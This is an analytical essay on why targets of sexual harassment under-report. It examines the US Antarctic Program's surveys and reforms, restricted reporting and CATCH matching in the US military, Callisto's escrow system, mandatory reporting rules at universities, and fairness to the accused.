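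Most studies of reporting cover only people who have experienced harassment. Blackstone and her colleagues estimated together who experiences harassment and who reports it, and allowed unmeasured traits to affect both. The unmeasured influences on the two had a strong negative correlation (−0.84), so people with traits that made harassment more likely seemed less likely to report it. The model implies that if the targets had been a random selection of the sample, about 70 percent would have reported, roughly twice the actual figure. Blackstone and her colleagues suggest that offenders choose targets partly because those people are unlikely to tell.

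The correlation shrank to −0.18 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for whether people had told a coworker and whether they had reported harassment during high school. They argue that these two measures capture the previously unmeasured traits. This is possible, but telling a coworker is part of how someone responds to harassment, so it is a poor measure of what the offender could have known beforehand.

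The study also had no information about offenders' motives. Fifty-nine percent of the sample had experienced at least one of the behaviours on the questionnaire, more than the quarter who called it harassment. Offenders' apparent selection of targets may therefore partly reflect differences in how targets label their experiences.

There was weak evidence that people who had had financial difficulties in the previous five years were more likely to report. This seems to contradict the idea that dependence causes silence, but some of them could have gotten into difficulty because they reported and then lost their jobs.

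If offenders choose people who will not report them, a recession gives them more such people to choose from. Much of the additional harassment would then fall on workers who never file a charge, so it would not affect the share of charges with merit. That share could therefore understate the growth in underreporting, although it could also overstate it if offenders' behaviour got worse.

### What this implies for small fields

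Applying these results to small fields is an inference, because Dahl and Knepper studied US employment in general, and the complainants in their data worked disproportionately in restaurants, hotels and shops. The inference is reasonable because the model concerns what a worker can expect after losing a job, whatever the cause. Equitable Growth, a US think tank, made a similar point in its summary of an early draft: workers have worse alternatives where there are few other employers, as well as where unemployment is high.

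Losing one job in a small field can rule out many others, because the next employer will probably ask the last one for a reference. Suppose this reduces V from 60 to 30 in the invented example. For the worker facing the more severe harassment, the expected loss from reporting rises from 12 to 27, which exceeds the expected gain of 14, so she stays silent too. There may then be no complaints whose quality could be assessed.

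In a small field, the problem would also last longer than a recession. A shop worker who keeps quiet while unemployment is high can complain about later harassment once other shops are hiring. A specialist with four possible employers faces much the same choice every year, even when the economy is strong. She may have good prospects outside the field, but taking them would mean giving up the career she trained for.

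The 2022 draft recommends more generous unemployment benefits and higher penalties for employers who retaliate, perhaps with the highest penalties during recessions. Benefits replace some income for a few months, which may be most of what a waiter loses, but they do not replace a reference or a place on a research project. For someone in a small field, a grant she can take to another institution would probably raise V more, as long as another institution would accept her.

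Retaliation also takes a different form in a small field, where an employer can give a lukewarm reference instead of firing someone. In the published data, about 70 percent of harassment charges involving retaliation included a firing, which leaves a record and may itself be illegal. A lukewarm reference is safer for the employer, so q could be higher in a small field.

Concern for reputation could make silence in small fields either less or more likely. In Dahl and Knepper's model, a public accusation damages an employer's reputation. News spreads quickly in a small field, and a laboratory known for harassment may struggle to recruit, so its leaders have some reason to stop the conduct early. But they have just as much reason to keep the accusation from becoming public, and discouraging a complaint is often easier than removing a valuable colleague.

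A complaints office in a small field that upholds most of the complaints it receives should therefore be careful about how it interprets that record. It may be investigating well, or it may be hearing only from people whose cases are so strong or serious that they were willing to risk their careers.

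## The US Antarctic Program, where one agency funds nearly all the work

Americans who want to work in Antarctica have few ways to get there except through the US Antarctic Program. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, pays for and manages the program. About 3,500 Americans take part each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Research Vessels and Scientific Leadership in Antarctica*. Most are not scientists. *Evaluation of Safety and Health Concerns in the U.S. Antarctic Program* (2025), by NSF's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, counts about 700 researchers a year and 2,500 people who keep the three stations running.

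### Work, housing and rehiring

Leidos, the main contractor since fiscal year 2017, and its subcontractors employ most people at the stations. Its contract is NSF's largest, worth $2.8 billion over nearly 15 years according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges for the U.S. National Science Foundation in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Researchers usually work for a university that holds an NSF grant.

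Many support staff work one season at a time and hope to be hired for the next. In a 2024 survey of recent participants, 48 percent of respondents were seasonal contractors (NSF, 2025). An employer can punish a seasonal worker for complaining simply by not offering her another contract, and she may never be able to prove why. A subcontractor might still hire her, but its business depends on Leidos.

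A worker's plans to return to Antarctica affect both what she risks and what she could gain by reporting misconduct. If she wanted only one season there, she loses little if nobody rehires her, but she also gains little from a successful complaint because she will soon be gone. Someone who has arranged her life around going back every year has more to lose from retaliation and more to gain from the offender's removal.

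People also live where they work. They eat together and share a few common rooms and bars, and nobody can leave at short notice. A target who complains may therefore keep meeting the offender at meals during an investigation. In the 2024 survey, 54 percent of targets said they felt nervous or scared about running into the person.

Each employer investigates complaints involving its own staff. If a subcontractor's mechanic harasses a graduate student, the case could involve her university, the subcontractor, Leidos and NSF. She may not know which of them can keep him away from the station.

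### The 2022 assessment

NSF commissioned outside specialists to examine sexual assault and harassment in the programme. They delivered their report in June 2022 and NSF published it that August. The specialists concluded that assault, harassment and stalking were problems in the community, and that NSF had no adequate system for learning about incidents or responding to them. According to the American Institute of Physics, many people felt "deeply betrayed by what they experience as a failure to hold offenders accountable".

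Staff distrusted both NSF and the contractors, while leaders were often unaware that harassment was a significant problem. We would expect this if leaders judged the problem by the complaints that reached them. Leidos told Congress that it had received no allegations of sexual assault between May 2017 and April 2022. The leaders of the House science committee called this untrue in a letter reproduced in Vote Smart's *Lucas and Lofgren Demand Clarity on Reports of Sexual Assault*, because Leidos had received an allegation in January 2020. A Leidos representative had said that the alleged assault took place before the company's contract began. Even one allegation in five years would be very few. In the 2024 survey, 13 respondents described acts that the researchers classed as sexual assault, though mostly from later seasons.

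The assessment is a poor source for estimating prevalence. Nick Perry of the Associated Press reported that 59 percent of the women in it had experienced harassment or assault, but the specialists recommended regular surveys to establish a baseline, which suggests they did not think they had one.

### Allegations and findings

The evidence of retaliation consists mostly of allegations. In August 2023 the Associated Press published accounts from women at McMurdo, the largest station, who said their employers had played down their complaints. One woman lost her job two months after reporting an assault, according to Perry. The timing is suspicious but doesn't establish why her employer dismissed her.

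When investigators from the NSF Office of Inspector General visited McMurdo in February 2023, people there said that those who reported harassment faced retaliation. They also said that punishments were inconsistent, and that human resources departments did not tell complainants how a case had ended or whether the offender could come back. The office's conclusion in its *Review of NSF's U.S. Antarctic Program Sexual Harassment Prevention and Response* (2024) was more limited: the Leidos contract set no standards for investigating harassment, which may have led to inconsistent investigations and contributed to distrust.

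Fear of retaliation is better documented than retaliation itself, and it extends beyond reports of harassment. In 2025 the NSF Office of Inspector General reported that some participants had been afraid to raise safety concerns. The same evaluation found problems with fire department staffing and equipment.

Some cases have ended in a finding of misconduct. A graduate student at Palmer Station said a postdoctoral researcher on her team had touched her inappropriately. NSF concluded that this more likely than not happened and banned the researcher from its Antarctic facilities for three years, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Case Closeout Memorandum* (2025). NSF also banned a subcontractor's employee for one year for misconduct, according to the same office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). These cases show that a report can now lead to a sanction, but not what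 happened to the people who reported.

### What NSF changed

Before 2022, NSF left harassment complaints mainly to the contractor. It then made many changes in about two years.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Contractor staff sent home for sexual assault or harassment cannot return for three years |
| Late 2022 | Training in how to intervene as a bystander; a victim advocate at the station during the summer season |
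| April 2023 | A helpline for participants |
| July 2023 | The inspector general's agents begin responding to concerns from Antarctica |
| November 2023 | A special assistant to NSF's director to lead the work on prevention and response |
| May 2024 | The first climate survey |

NSF also set up a dedicated office, made the advocate's services confidential and required Leidos to provide more information about complaints. Allen and Ferranti (2025) write in *NSF's Response to the Report Based on Findings* that the office now tracks every report until it is closed and regularly updates the person affected. People who want to change rooms because of an incident can ask NSF's polar office directly, so they depend less on their employer for housing.

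In the reporting rule, these measures mostly raise p, the chance of action, or lower c, the burden of the process. NSF also produced a guide on retaliation, but none of the listed changes assures seasonal workers who complain that they will be considered fairly for the next season.

NSF was slower to set standards for the contractor's investigations. It argued that the federal rule on contractors' ethics programmes did not mention sexual harassment, and that it would need an exemption to demand more. Instead, it put stronger terms into the next contract, worth up to $8 billion over 20 years. NSF plans to evaluate whether the new contractor's investigations are timely, thorough, consistent and independent. The House committee's leaders had not been satisfied with an earlier draft and asked for more consistent reporting structures and better protection from retaliation, according to Ripon Advance's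 *More must be done by NSF to protect sexual assault victims*.

The engineering company KBR won the new contract. Battelle, a research organisation, protested the award in June 2026, with a decision due by 21 September, according to OrangeSlices' *Protest Filed* (2026). The new contract's stronger terms therefore did not affect the 2024 survey.

### How many people reported

Soteria Solutions, a company that specialises in preventing sexual violence, ran the survey between May and July 2024. NSF invited 2,760 people who had been in Antarctica during the 2022 to 2024 seasons, and 679 (25 percent) took part.

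Of those who answered the questions about their own experiences, 41 percent had experienced at least one of 23 listed behaviours, most often sexual remarks or jokes. The figure was 57 percent for women and 27 percent for men. Women made up 41 percent of respondents but 30 percent of the people invited. Weighting the two rates by each sex's share of the people invited gives about 36 percent overall, if those who answered were typical of their sex.

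In its summary, NSF gives 20.2 percent as the share of people affected who made an official report. That is too high, because the calculation leaves out everyone who told nobody. The tables give these numbers for each person's most recent incident:

- 235 people answered the question about whether they had told anyone
- 94 of them had, 106 had not, and 35 preferred not to answer
- 19 of the 94 made an official report, and in another 10 cases the person they told did so.

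The reporting rate was about 8 percent (19 of 235), or 12 percent including reports by someone else. Even if everyone who declined to answer either question had made a report, the rate would be only 25 percent. The 8 percent is close to the rates that the National Academies cite for university staff and federal employees, but the surveys asked about different behaviours, so the similarity doesn't show that Antarctica is typical.

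The summary also lists 28 supervisors (32.3 percent) as having officially reported, which is impossible if only 19 people reported. The percentages for supervisors and other staff fit the 94 people who told anyone at all, so they probably describe disclosure of any kind. If so, supervisors were less likely than other staff to tell anyone.

Of the 94 people who told someone, 65 told a colleague, 38 a supervisor or commanding officer, 19 the confidential advocate, and 19 human resources. The advocate had been in place for only two summers. Some who told the advocate might otherwise have told nobody, though others might have gone to human resources.

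### Why people stayed silent

Soteria asked for reasons from two groups, people who had told nobody and people who had told someone but made no official report. Each person could give several reasons. NSF's summary mixes up some of the two groups' answers, so the figures below come from the detailed tables.

| Reason | Told nobody (106 people) | Told someone, made no official report (60 people) |
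|---|---|---|
| It was not serious enough | 58% | 60% |
| The offender would not be punished | 24% | 47% |
| Nobody would take it seriously | 30% | 37% |
| Fear of social retaliation | 12% | 35% |
| Decided to handle it alone | 39% | 32% |
| It happens all the time and nobody reports it | 21% | 27% |
| Fear of retaliation by the employer | 8% | 25% |
| Did not know whom to tell | 8% | 8% |

Of the 60 people in the second group, 28 doubted that the offender would be punished, while only 15 chose the answer about retaliation by the employer. That answer covered not being rehired, as well as dismissal, demotion and bad reviews. The risk of not being rehired was therefore not the main reason people gave, though it is central to explaining how seasonal contracts discourage complaints. More people feared being shunned than feared retaliation by their employer, which makes sense in a place where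 colleagues are also neighbours.

Both kinds of fear were about three times as common among people who had told someone as among people who had told nobody. Perhaps their incidents were more serious, so they had more reason to think about what a report would involve. Friends may also have warned them. Either way, if people who told nobody began to consider a report, fear might matter more to them than their answers suggest.

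The most common answer, that the incident was not serious enough, is hard to interpret. Many of the incidents were remarks or jokes, and some people who gave this answer surely meant it. Soteria suggests that such behaviour had come to seem normal. Forty-three percent of respondents agreed that sexual jokes and innuendo were a normal part of deployment. Emerson's cost reduction, in which people with little power become less bothered by a situation, could produce the same answer.

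About 85 percent of respondents knew how to report misconduct, so not knowing the procedures explains little of why people don't report. However, 61 percent thought that sanctions were not the same for everyone.

Most offenders had no direct authority over the target. Only 6 percent of targets said the offender was their own supervisor, and another 12 percent named someone else's supervisor. But an employer may also protect a worker who isn't a supervisor if that worker would be hard to replace. NSF's report describes how hard it is to punish a highly qualified contractor who counts as "essential staff". Punishing one is probably hardest in the middle of a season, when a replacement may be unable to reach the station.

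### Whether anything improved

These figures cannot show whether prevalence, reporting or trust changed after 2022, because the 2024 survey was the first of its kind. It was meant as a baseline, but it covered seasons when the reforms were already under way, so it does not describe conditions before them.

The 59 percent of women in press coverage of the 2022 assessment can't be soundly compared with the 57 percent in the 2024 survey, because the two studies had different purposes and methods. Within the 2024 survey, 52 people dated their most recent incident to the summer season beginning in 2022 and 96 to the following summer. These counts don't show that harassment nearly doubled, because the question was about the latest incident, so anyone harassed in both summers was counted only in the second.

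The survey suggests that trust is low but can't show whether it has changed. Doubts about punishment were still common two years after the assessment. When people were asked whether their latest incident was part of a series, about a fifth preferred not to answer. Soteria interprets this as distrust of the survey's anonymity, but some of them may have found the question painful.

A second survey could show changes in both harassment and reporting, which a count of complaints cannot. It would still be hard to say which reform had worked, because the advocate, helpline, training and bans all began within months of one another.

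Budget cuts could also undo some of the progress. NSF's request for fiscal year 2026 would cut the inspector general's budget by 26 percent and the office's staff from 92 to 66. NSF expected to lose a quarter of its own staff between 2024 and 2026. If investigations slow down, people who already doubt that a report will lead to anything will have more reason to doubt it.

### What is particular to Antarctica

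Much of this would not apply to an ordinary small field. About 70 percent of the people invited to the survey were men, and over half of respondents had spent less than a year in total with the programme. Just over half of the most recent incidents took place outside working hours, usually in rooms that everyone shares. Members of a university department can normally go home at night, though they experience some of these conditions during a few weeks of fieldwork.

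Alcohol seems to matter less than the station's reputation might suggest. It was involved in 24 percent of the most recent incidents, and Soteria concluded that it was no stronger an indicator of victimisation than other factors. But the survey had no comparison group at a station without alcohol.

The effects of having a single funder are more likely to apply elsewhere. For example, a researcher who loses NSF's goodwill cannot easily take the same Antarctic project to another American funder. The survey did not test this directly, since most respondents were support staff, who feared their employer or colleagues. Shared housing and social life may add to the pressure in other small fields, including AI safety, but their effect in Antarctica cannot be separated from that of isolation.

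A single funder also has unusual power to act against offenders. NSF could bar a postdoc from every US station even though he worked for a university, and one contract change applied the three-year ban to Leidos and all its subcontractors. In a field with many independent funders, an offender banned by one may be able to turn to another.

A funder with this power may not use it. NSF relied on the contractor for years and could not easily replace a company that ran all three stations. In Emerson's terms, each depended on the other. NSF's influence over universities is also limited. In a February 2025 review of 100 institutions that receive NSF grants, the NSF Office of Inspector General found that most had not written NSF's harassment terms into their policies.

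NSF, however, could check whether people are right to fear not being rehired, which few other funders could do. Its dedicated office tracks every report, and one contractor and its subcontractors do most of the hiring. NSF could require these companies to share their records, then check whether people who complained and applied for another season were rehired less often than colleagues in similar jobs. Only a few people complain each year, so the comparison would take several seasons. It would also have to account for bad performance reviews, which may themselves be retaliation.

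## Confidential and matched reports in the US armed forces and universities

People in Antarctica could tell NSF's confidential advocate about misconduct without starting an investigation. The US armed forces have offered a similar choice since 2005, on a much larger scale. Service members depend heavily on their employer because they cannot simply resign and a commander can affect their duties, leave and promotion.

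### Restricted and unrestricted reports

Before 2005, when a service member told the military authorities about a sexual assault, they usually opened a criminal investigation, and the service member's commander learned of it. Someone who wanted only medical care or counselling had to accept both consequences or stay silent. In June 2005 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, introduced the option of reporting confidentially.

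An unrestricted report of sexual assault goes to military criminal investigators, and the commander is notified. A restricted report is confidential, and the victim makes it to a response coordinator, a victim advocate or a healthcare worker, who can arrange treatment and other support. According to *Appendix B* of the Department of War's latest annual report on sexual assault, staff taking a restricted report neither ask for nor record the alleged offender's identity. The victim can convert a restricted report into an unrestricted one at any time.

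A restricted report is closer to disclosure than to a formal report, because the people who receive it cannot investigate or punish anyone. In the reporting rule, it lowers q, the chance of retaliation, because few people who could retaliate find out. But it also leaves almost no chance of action against the offender unless the target converts it to an unrestricted report.

An unrestricted report carries more risk, but it lets the target request an expedited transfer to another unit or base. Commanders approved 667 of 687 such requests in fiscal year 2025. A transfer works like an outside option because the target can get away from the offender and keep her career. A doctoral student in a speciality with four laboratories cannot expect anything similar.

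### The reporting rate since 2010

Every two or three years, the department surveys service members about unwanted sexual contact in the past year. It then divides the number of reports by the estimated number of people affected. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Sexual Assault in the Military* (2026) gives these figures:

| Year | People affected (estimate) | Reports | Estimated reporting rate |
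|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19,300 | 2,532 | 13% |
| 2012 | 26,000 | 2,828 | 11% |
| 2014 | 20,300 | 4,744 | 23% |
| 2016 | 14,900 | 4,794 | 32% |
| 2018 | 20,500 | 6,053 | 30% |
| 2021 | 35,900 | 7,260 | 20% |
| 2023 | 29,000 | 7,266 | 25% |
| 2025 | 20,500 | 6,843 | 33% |

These rates are higher than most university rates, partly because the department includes restricted reports. Of the 6,843 reports in 2025, 4,222 were unrestricted, so the rate for reports that could lead to an investigation was about 21 percent. The department also counts reports of assaults from any point in a person's service, while the survey asks only about the past year. A report made in 2025 about an assault in 2019 therefore raises the 2025 rate.

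The survey questions have changed too. The department considers its figures up to 2018 roughly comparable with one another, but not with those from 2021 onwards. Part of the apparent drop from 30 to 20 percent between 2018 and 2021 may therefore come from the new questions.

The estimated reporting rate has risen since 2023 because the estimated number of people affected fell by 29 percent, while reports fell by only 6 percent. If the number of people affected had stayed at 29,000, the reporting rate in 2025 would have been 24 percent, slightly lower than in 2023. Defense officials have long treated an increase in reports as a sign of confidence in the system, according to KBSI's *More troops are reporting unwanted sexual contact, but numbers still fall* (2026). By that measure, confidence fell in 2025, even though the estimated reporting rate rose.

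### Whether the confidential option made the difference

Many people use restricted reporting. The forces received 1,995 restricted reports in 2016 and 3,574 in 2025. The 2025 figure was 45 percent of all reports that year, before any conversions. Targets converted 598 of the 3,574 (17 percent) to unrestricted reports. The conversion count stops three months after the fiscal year ends, so it misses people who convert later.

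The share converted has fallen from 23 percent in 2019. This could mean that people have become less willing to face an investigation, or that the confidential option now attracts more hesitant people who would otherwise have told nobody. The conversion rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the fall is good or bad news.

The series cannot show how much restricted reporting raised the overall rate. The earliest survey in the department's comparison dates from 2006, a year after the policy began, so it has no earlier rate for comparison. The largest jump came between 2012 and 2014, when Congress and the press were paying close attention to the problem and the forces had begun giving targets their own lawyers. Since then the department has limited punishment for minor offences, such as underage drinking, that come to light through a report. In December 2023 it moved most decisions about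 prosecution from commanders to special lawyers. Any of these changes could have affected reporting, and so could changes in public attitudes.

If the department had introduced restricted reporting at some bases before others, researchers could have used the later bases as a control group to separate its effect from changes in news coverage and national attitudes, which would have affected both groups. Restricted reports may also have replaced some unrestricted ones, since some people who chose confidentiality might have asked for an investigation if that had been the only way to get help. Between 2021 and 2025, unrestricted reports fell by 21 percent, while the number that stayed restricted rose by 19 percent.

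Even with the confidential option, about two-thirds of those affected appear to make no report. Their most common reasons in 2025 were that nothing would be done, that the incident was not serious enough, and that coworkers would turn against them. Confidentiality can directly address only the fear of coworkers' reactions, and only for people who believe their report will stay private. Only 41 percent of women said they would trust the military to protect their privacy after an assault, compared with 64 percent of men.

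### Waiting for someone else to speak

Someone who reports an offender alone takes a greater risk than someone who joins an existing complaint, because no one else supports her account and the offender knows whom to blame. If he has several targets, each may therefore prefer to wait until another has reported. This first-mover problem can keep them all silent even when they would all report together.

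Suppose the same man has harassed two women in a small field, and that B = 10, L = 12 and c = 1 in the reporting rule (all numbers in this example are invented). A woman who reports alone has a 0.2 chance of action and a 0.5 chance of retaliation, for an expected net loss of 5. If both report, the chance of action rises to 0.8 and the chance of retaliation falls to 0.1, for an expected net gain of 5.8 each. Each woman can therefore expect to gain from reporting only if she thinks the other is more than 46 percent likely to report. Both report if each puts that likelihood at 60 percent, but neither does if each puts it at 30 percent, even though the offence and the complaints office are the same.

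Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They found that people underreport if and only if misconduct is widespread. The underreporting in the model comes from people's uncertainty about one another, which matters, they explain, because several reports corroborate a pattern of behaviour. A man's only target may also keep quiet, but for other reasons, since that person has nobody to wait for.

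In the model, publicity can increase reporting even if no procedure changes. A campaign such as #MeToo may lead each target to expect that others will speak, according to the Rotman School of Management's *Game theory shows why sexual misconduct is underreported*. Cheng and Hsiaw also show that policies to encourage reporting can fail or backfire. For example, managers may avoid mentoring subordinates, which would harm junior people in fields where they need a senior person's support. The model is theoretical and does not measure how often any of this happens.

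### Sealed reports and the chance of a match

In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed the matching escrow as a way around the first-mover problem. A target gives her allegation to a trusted intermediary, who passes it to the authorities only if a set number of other people accuse the same person. Cheng and Hsiaw study a similar arrangement, which they call a holding tank.

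In the example of the two women, an escrow removes the danger of reporting alone. If the time and distress of making an entry amount to 0.3 for a woman, making one is worthwhile once she thinks the chance of a match is a little over 5 percent, instead of the 46 percent she needed before. A match may also change her reasons for reporting. Doleac (2026) points out in *A Terrible Human Problem* that independent reports make each other more credible, and that some people are more willing to report if it might stop a serial offender.

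However, an escrow works only if many people use it. Suppose one offender has four targets, and each enters the system with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that nobody enters is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 29 percent. That leaves about a 5 percent chance that two or more enter and produce a match.

| Chance that each target enters | Chance of a match, four targets | Chance of a match, two targets |
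|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 25% |

When an offender has four targets, raising participation fivefold raises the chance of a match about thirteenfold. A system that few people have heard of will therefore produce very few matches, and people who learn this have less reason to use it. The system cannot help someone who is an offender's only target.

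An escrow can also make things worse if people use it instead of reporting directly. If each of the four targets had a 0.1 chance of making an ordinary complaint, the complaints office would have a 34 percent chance of hearing from at least one of them. If they put those complaints into an escrow instead, that chance would fall to 5 percent. The escrow would have to attract about three times as many people to make up the difference. An escrow should therefore also make it easy to report directly, and users should be told plainly that nobody will act on an entry until there is a match.

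The calculation assumes that the four people decide independently, which is unlikely. A talk at their department about the escrow might lead several to enter in the same week, making a match more likely than in the table. A powerful offender might frighten all four, making the chance that any of them enters much lower than average.

### The military's CATCH programme

The armed forces have run a matching system called CATCH (Catch a Serial Offender) since August 2019. The target gets a username and password from a response coordinator or victim advocate, according to the Department of War's *CATCH Fact Sheet SVC VLC*, and then enters what she knows about the suspect. Specially trained criminal investigators from each service look for matches, according to the department's *CATCH Program Procedures*. They work at a headquarters, not at the target's base, so she does not have to trust investigators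 who may know the suspect.

The investigators compare entries with open investigations as well as with one another, so a single entry can produce a match if someone else has already made an unrestricted report about the same man. Staff then tell the person who made the entry about the match, and she decides whether to take part in an investigation.

By the end of September 2025, CATCH had received 3,571 entries and produced 203 matches, or about one match for every 18 entries. In fiscal year 2025, it received 572 entries and produced 48 matches, or about one for every 12. The match rate may be rising because each new entry has more old ones to match, but these are small numbers.

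Low participation probably explains part of the low match rate. The forces received about 20,000 restricted reports between fiscal years 2020 and 2025, so there were less than a fifth as many CATCH entries as people who might have made one. Many offenders may also have targeted only one person who could use CATCH, and some targets do not know who assaulted them. In 2024 the department opened CATCH to people who had made no official report, and to some former service members and civilian employees. This should help, because someone unwilling to make even a restricted report may be especially reluctant to be the first to report an offender.

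### Callisto

Callisto is a US nonprofit that built a matching system for universities. Its early version, Callisto Campus, held a student's report until another student named the same person, then sent both to the university, according to Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. A later version, Callisto Vault, did not involve the university. Anyone with an active US university email address could open an account.

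To use the matching system, users entered the state where the incident happened, their contact details, and a unique identifier for the offender, such as a phone number or social media account. The entry was encrypted. If someone else entered the same identifier, Callisto had a legal counsellor review the match and contact each person separately. The accused would learn of the match only if one of the users took action and mentioned it. Users could also write a private, time-stamped record of what had happened.

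Callisto covered many universities at once, which matters when an offender moves between institutions. A professor might harass one student at his own university, another at a conference and a third during a visit abroad. Each institution would receive at most one complaint. Callisto's *Our Impact* mentions matches between people on opposite coasts, and groups of three or more people who named the same offender. It lists accounts in 49 states but gives no total for entries or matches, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the system succeeded.

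Callisto published one account from a student who had a match. She was assaulted in early 2022 and felt unable to report it, but thought she would do so at once if she learned that the man had harmed others. Nearly two years later she made an entry, and had a match within months. She then learned that he had harmed several more students. None had known about the others, and by her account each had wanted to report but could not do it alone. They then made a complaint to their university. The account illustrates the first-mover problem, but Callisto published it during a fundraising appeal, so it is unlikely to be typical.

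The student also repeats Callisto's claim that serial offenders commit 90 percent of campus assaults. This figure appears to come from a 2002 study by David Lisak and Paul Miller at one university, where repeat offenders accounted for about nine in ten of the rapes that male students described committing. Kevin Swartout and colleagues found in a 2015 paper that most men who committed rape in college did so in only one academic year. Other researchers have disputed their analysis. If repeat offenders are less common than Callisto assumes, matching can help fewer people.

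Callisto may not exist long enough for many of its entries to find a match. In September 2024, Callisto (2024) announced that it would probably close without another $1 million, and it stopped accepting new accounts. Less than two months later, it announced that an appeal had raised enough for it to continue. But in 2026 Callisto shut its portal and its board began closing the organisation, according to Ryan (2026), in *On Cornell, the culture of impunity, a solution that worked*. Ryan, a board member, wrote on 28 October that only a large sum of money within a month could save it.

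An escrow needs stable funding more than most services do. A counselling centre that closes has still helped its past clients, but an unmatched entry is useful only if the system is still running when another target reports the same person. In 2024 Callisto said that if it dissolved, it would have to delete its data after giving people time to download their own records. A government department or a large professional society may be better able to run an escrow for decades, though targets may trust it less.

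### The claim that visitors were five times likelier to report

Callisto used to claim that survivors who visited its campus website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not. This comparison does not show that the website caused anyone to report, because survivors chose whether to visit, and those already thinking of reporting are more likely to look for information about how to do it.

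Suppose a university has 1,000 survivors. One hundred are already inclined to report, and half of them will. Of the other 900, 3 percent will. Half of the inclined group visit the site, compared with 5 percent of the others, and the site does not change whether anyone reports.

| | Survivors | Number who report | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited the site | 95 | 26 | 28% |
| Did not visit | 905 | 51 | 6% |

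In this example, visitors are five times as likely to report even though the site changed nothing. The real site may well have helped some people. A better test would compare universities with and without the system, and include everyone who had been assaulted, whether or not they visited the site.

### When employees have to report

Many US universities require employees to report sexual misconduct that a student tells them about, rather than letting the student choose whether it stays confidential. The report goes to the office that handles complaints under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. A student who confides in a lecturer may therefore get a message from an official she never meant to contact. She can usually decline to take part in an investigation, but she cannot withdraw the information the lecturer passed on.

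Kathryn Holland, Lilia Cortina and Jennifer Freyd examined the policies of 150 universities in *Compelled Disclosure of College Sexual Assault* (2018). They found that 69 percent of the policies required all employees to report and another 19 percent required most to do so. A Texas law passed in 2019 made it a crime for a university employee to knowingly fail to report.

The main argument for these rules is that they stop people from burying complaints. Athletes at Michigan State University told coaches and trainers about Larry Nassar, a team doctor, many years before his arrest, but nobody with the power to stop him acted. A rule that covers all employees can also reveal patterns, because one office hears about every incident. That office can connect two accounts even if neither student decided to report, which is a different way to address the first-mover problem.

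The argument against mandatory reporting rules is that students who know about them may tell nobody, in which case the students lose a source of support and the university learns less. Holland and her colleagues found little evidence that the rules have the benefits universities expect, but they also had little direct evidence on how many students the rules deter. In a survey by Christina Mancini and colleagues (2016), most students supported mandatory reporting, although many worried about unintended effects. But students in such surveys are answering only about an imagined disclosure.

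Evidence on domestic violence comes closer to actual behaviour. Carrie Lippy and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 2,000 people who had contacted a US helpline, and over a third said fear of a mandatory report had kept them from asking someone for help. The consequences they feared, such as a police visit or losing their children, differ from those facing students, but the result makes it plausible that compulsory reporting deters a substantial minority from disclosing.

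The popularity of restricted reports in the military also suggests that many people value control over what happens after they report. Some of the people who made restricted reports would still have come forward if every such report had automatically led to an investigation, but it is hard to believe that all of them would have.

A university can require only some of its employees to report. The University of Oregon has done this since 2017, and most of its other employees must instead offer information and support and follow the student's wishes. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a dean who can remove an offender should not be able to leave a complaint unreported, but a lecturer with no such power may be more useful as a confidant. The policy will work only if students know, before they start talking, which employees must report.

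### Ombuds offices and anonymous channels

An ombuds office can confidentially explain the rules, discuss someone's options or mediate, but it normally does not investigate or punish anyone. Going to one is therefore disclosure and not a formal report. The National Academies recommended less formal ways to record an incident for a similar reason, that people need somewhere to go before they are ready to complain.

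There is little good evidence on whether ombuds offices increase formal reporting or reduce misconduct. Offices publish how many people visit and what they discuss, but confidentiality makes it hard to follow those people afterwards. It is also unclear which result would count as success. An ombuds officer who helps a student change supervisors may have served her well while leaving the supervisor free to mistreat the next student. An officer can warn a dean, without naming anyone, that several people have raised concerns about one department, but if it has six doctoral students, the dean may guess who they are.

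The evidence for anonymous channels is somewhat better. In a 2020 paper, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from a company that runs internal reporting systems for many US firms. Firms whose employees used these systems more had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits afterwards. Managers may have used the reports to fix problems early. But well-run firms may also both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so the systems may explain only part of the difference. The records covered workplace problems of all kinds, not just harassment.

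An anonymous report can still be futile, and anonymity can lower p. Investigators may be unable to ask an anonymous person for details, and they may be unable to pursue a complaint about private conduct without identifying the target. Few students in the Amsterdam experiment reported the unethical study, even though the form was anonymous.

### What these systems mean for the accused

A restricted report does the accused little harm, because the staff who receive it do not record his name. But in a matching system, an accusation may stay in the database for years without his knowing. The target can write down her account while her memory is fresh and keep her messages, but he has no reason to do the same. By the time a second person makes an entry about him, the messages, receipts or witnesses that could have supported his version may be gone.

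Two matching reports are strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose one report in 20 is false or mistaken. If errors occur independently, the chance that two reports are both wrong is 1 in 400. But if the second person reinterpreted an ambiguous event after hearing the first person's story, the same mistake could explain both reports, and the chance could be much closer to 1 in 20. Investigators should find out whether the two people knew each other and what each had heard before making an entry. They should also judge each allegation on its own evidence, since a match shows only that two people named the same person.

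An escrow makes accusing someone less risky for honest and dishonest people alike. A lone false entry normally leads to nothing, which protects the accused better than an ordinary complaints office does. Two people who coordinate, or one person with two accounts, could defeat this protection. Callisto's review by a legal counsellor was a partial safeguard, but the counsellor worked for the accusers and did not hear from the accused.

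Proven false reports of sexual assault seem to be uncommon. David Lisak and colleagues (2010) examined 136 reports made to one US university over ten years and classed 5.9 percent as false. In less than 1 percent of military cases in 2025, investigators found evidence that the alleged offence had not happened. Neither figure measures how many accused people are innocent. In another 1,169 cases, the military took no disciplinary action because the evidence was insufficient, there were legal obstacles, or the target did not want to take part. Those accused in these cases probably included both guilty and innocent people, in unknown proportions.

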